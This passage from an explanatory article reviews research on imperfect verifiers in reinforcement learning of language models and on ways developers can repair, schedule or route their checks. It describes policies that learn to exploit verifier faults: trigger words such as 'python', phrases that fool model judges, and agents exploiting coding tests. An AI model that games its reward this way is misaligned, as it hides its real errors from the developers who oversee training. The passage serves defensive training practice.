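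An audit before training won't find every fault. Programs written during training revealed gaps in the tests for 74 tasks where Zhang's first audit had found no faults, because 16 samples per task were often too few to expose one. A second audit required no extra sampling, since the training run had already produced these programs.

Repairs would give a developer a more accurate training score but might not improve the model, since Zhang's stricter tests barely raised accuracy on other tasks. Repairs are easier to justify when they are cheap. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated process that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60, and another project that reduced the rate of exploits by AI agents from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering their success rate.

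Developers can repair model judges too, though less completely. In one study described in the survey, researchers searched for short phrases that made a judge approve wrong answers, then trained the judge to resist them. Across ten runs, the mean number of wrong approvals during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judges recurred. But a new search found phrases that made the retrained judges approve 8.75 to 31 percent of wrong answers.

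### Using a perfect checker now and then

If a reliable verifier is too expensive to use on every answer, a developer can use it for some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic task by alternating between a faulty verifier and a perfect one. When the fault alone would have caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier in every tenth step let the model make up most of the loss, but later in training. When the fault involved the word "python", which had caused a collapse, the same schedule only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect verifier in every second step.

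A run of 500 steps with 256 answers per step produces 128,000 answers. Checking every tenth step requires 12,800 perfect checks, and checking every second step requires 64,000.

In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger even when accuracy recovered, and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then approved every answer, so nearly all the useful training came from the steps with the perfect checker.

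Using the perfect checker to find the fault and then repairing the verifier would probably use less of the oversight budget. If 1 percent of approved answers were wrong and depended on the same trigger, a random sample of 300 approvals would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. A reviewer might need several examples to recognise the pattern, but finding them would still take far fewer than 64,000 checks. Egashira and colleagues didn't test this approach, and a fault less obvious than a single word could take much longer to identify.

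### Making a verifier stricter

Another option is to train the verifier itself to avoid missed errors. Li and colleagues gave their verifier a reward of +1 for a correct verdict, −0.3 for rejecting a right answer and −0.8 for accepting a wrong one. Let p be the verifier's probability that an answer is wrong. The expected rewards are:

- accept: (1 − p) − 0.8p = 1 − 1.8p
- reject: p − 0.3(1 − p) = 1.3p − 0.3

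Rejecting has the higher expected reward when p is above 0.42, compared with 0.5 under equal penalties. The threshold moves less than it would if only the penalties counted, because a wrong verdict also forfeits the reward of +1. The total loss is 1.8 for a missed error and 1.3 for a false criticism, which makes a missed error about 1.4 times as bad.

Normalisation could weaken the effect further. If a group contained only verdicts on one wrong answer, every reward would be either +1 or −0.8, and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the size of the penalty. The asymmetry can remain only if a group mixes verdicts on right and wrong answers or contains formatting errors, which have their own penalty.

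Li and colleagues report that the false-positive ratio fell to about 0.6 with unequal penalties and stayed higher with equal ones. A ratio of 0.6 would still leave many missed errors. They don't report how much the penalties alone changed the policy's accuracy, or how many more correct answers the stricter verifier rejected, so it's unclear whether missing fewer errors was worth rejecting more correct answers.

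### Choosing which outputs to check

The same study also offers evidence on routing, the choice of which outputs to check. Its policy has no answer key, so it writes 64 answers to each problem and treats the most common one as correct. Its confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one. Below 40 percent, the verifier checks up to five candidate answers eight times each, and training skips the problem if none passes more than half of its checks. Between 40 and 60 percent, the verifier does not check the most common answer. Above 60 percent, training assumes the most common answer is right and uses it to improve the verifier.

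Verification beat majority voting by more than 5 points when confidence was low but barely beat it in the middle range, so checking every problem would have wasted effort. The benefit to the policy was less consistent. In a comparison without the method's bonus for varied answers, the verifier raised average accuracy on five tests from 35.8 to 37.0 percent. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points on AIME25 but fell by 1.7 on AMC and 0.8 on GPQA, a set of science questions.

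Gupta and Joshi cite stronger evidence for routing from another study of training without an answer key. Supplying correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Some random checks are still necessary because a policy can be confidently wrong. A system that checks only uncertain answers would never catch a mistake that all 64 answers share.

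### Relabel old data or collect more?

A developer with an existing dataset can spend the budget on correcting its labels or on collecting new ones. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports no experiment that compares the two at equal cost, but the theory of noisy labels allows a rough estimate. The number of examples needed grows with 1/J², so a noisy label is worth about J² as much as a perfect one. Rechecking it perfectly therefore adds about 1 − J² of a perfect label's value, while collecting another noisy label adds about J².

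| Random error rate (α = β) | Value of a noisy label | New noisy labels worth one perfect recheck |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 24 |

If 5 percent of labels are wrong, it is better to buy new labels than to recheck old ones, unless a recheck costs less than a quarter as much as a new label. If 40 percent are wrong, a recheck is worthwhile even if it costs 20 times as much as a new label. This assumes that the developer rechecks labels at random and that new outputs cost nothing to produce. A reviewer who knows which labels are most doubtful would get more from each recheck.

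Repeating a noisy label is usually a poor substitute for a perfect one. At a 20 percent error rate, a majority vote of three independent labels is wrong 10.4 percent of the time and worth 0.63 of a perfect label, or 0.21 per label used. If the three labels were on different outputs, each would be worth 0.36.

This reasoning fails for systematic errors, because new labels from the same source repeat the old mistakes. Zhu and Kang's answer keys copied the policy's own errors, and Gupta and Joshi note that re-verifying the keys was the only remedy that worked. They also report that 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used coding benchmark, had errors.

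A developer might instead train on problems that are easy to check. Xu and colleagues tried this with 5,000 questions with simple numerical answers from another dataset. The two policies averaged 49.2 and 56.6 percent, below the 51.8 and 57.2 percent they reached when trained on the hard-to-check questions with the rule-based checker alone. The datasets also differed in other ways, but avoiding hard-to-check questions appears to lower scores.

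### Precision or Youden's J?

When two verifiers make different mistakes, developers have to decide which one to use. Gupta and Joshi list how to choose as an open disagreement. They say Rad and colleagues advise maximising J, while Plesner and colleagues advise putting precision first, but the current version of the Plesner paper doesn't include that advice.

The word "precision" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. OpenAI prioritizes precision in its code reviewer to keep developers' trust, which means making fewer false criticisms. For a verifier, prioritizing precision means accepting fewer wrong answers.

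The table compares GRPO's learning speed under a strict verifier and a balanced one, using Rad and colleagues' formula for random errors. Higher values are better.

| | Strict (α = 0.60, β = 0.01) | Balanced (α = 0.10, β = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Precision when 10% of answers are right | 82% | 33% |
| Speed at 10% right, very large groups | 1.81 | 1.58 |
| Speed at 10% right, groups of eight | 0.97 | 1.40 |
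| Speed at 80% right, very large groups | 0.83 | 1.64 |

The strict verifier trains the policy faster only when most answers are wrong and the groups are very large. With groups of eight, it would give no rewards in about two-thirds of them. J is usually the better guide for random errors, even though two-thirds of the answers the balanced verifier approves at the start are wrong.

A high score on either measure does not protect against a fault that the policy can exploit. If the policy learned to trigger a missed error every time it was wrong, β would rise to 1. The balanced verifier's J would fall from 0.70 to −0.10, and the strict verifier's from 0.39 to −0.60. A starting precision of 82 percent would not prevent this. Before comparing verifiers by J, a developer should check whether the wrong answers each one approves share a feature that the policy could reproduce.

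How training uses the verdict also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a tool-based verifier with a precision of only 25 to 39 percent. It improved training in all 15 combinations of model and test when its verdicts only gave some votes more weight, but it made training worse when used to discard answers.

### An order of checks for three settings

For **written critiques**, it makes sense to remove false claims first, because each one points to something a reviewer can verify, and imitation training teaches the model to repeat it. If a model used the critiques to produce corrected outputs, the reviewer should check those at the same time, since correcting a fault that didn't exist may have added a made-up detail. The reviewer should then check critiques that report no errors in difficult drafts, where a missed error is most likely. Critiques that identify an error without saying how to fix it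 can usually wait, unless the model could not work out the fix itself. If most drafts are flawed and the critic still approves many of them, the reviewer should check the approvals first.

With a **fixed dataset of labels or preferences**, the developer should first compare small random samples from each source, language, format and range of lengths. A group in which most labels are wrong needs relabelling, because more data of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake. Answer keys that match one of the policy's common errors are similarly urgent. For the remaining random errors, whether to recheck labels or collect more depends on how frequent the errors are and how much a check costs. Preferences between two nearly equal answers can come last, since even a careful reviewer may not be able to say which is better.

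**Online reinforcement learning** needs checks before it begins. A developer can sample answers from the starting policy, apply a stricter check to those the verifier approves, and repair the tests that let the most errors through. The developer should also check early any problems on which the verifier rejects every answer. In Xu and colleagues' runs, the rule-based checker rewarded no answer on about half of the problems early in training, but language models found a correct answer for all but 35 percent of the problems. Restoring one reward in a group of eight answers gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 on a problem from which the policy would otherwise have learned nothing.

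During training, the developer should keep checking random samples of approved answers. If several wrong ones share a phrase, a format or a trick, the developer should pause training and repair the verifier before doing anything else. Otherwise, a small model can recheck rejected answers, and the developer can shift more of the budget to rejections as the policy improves.
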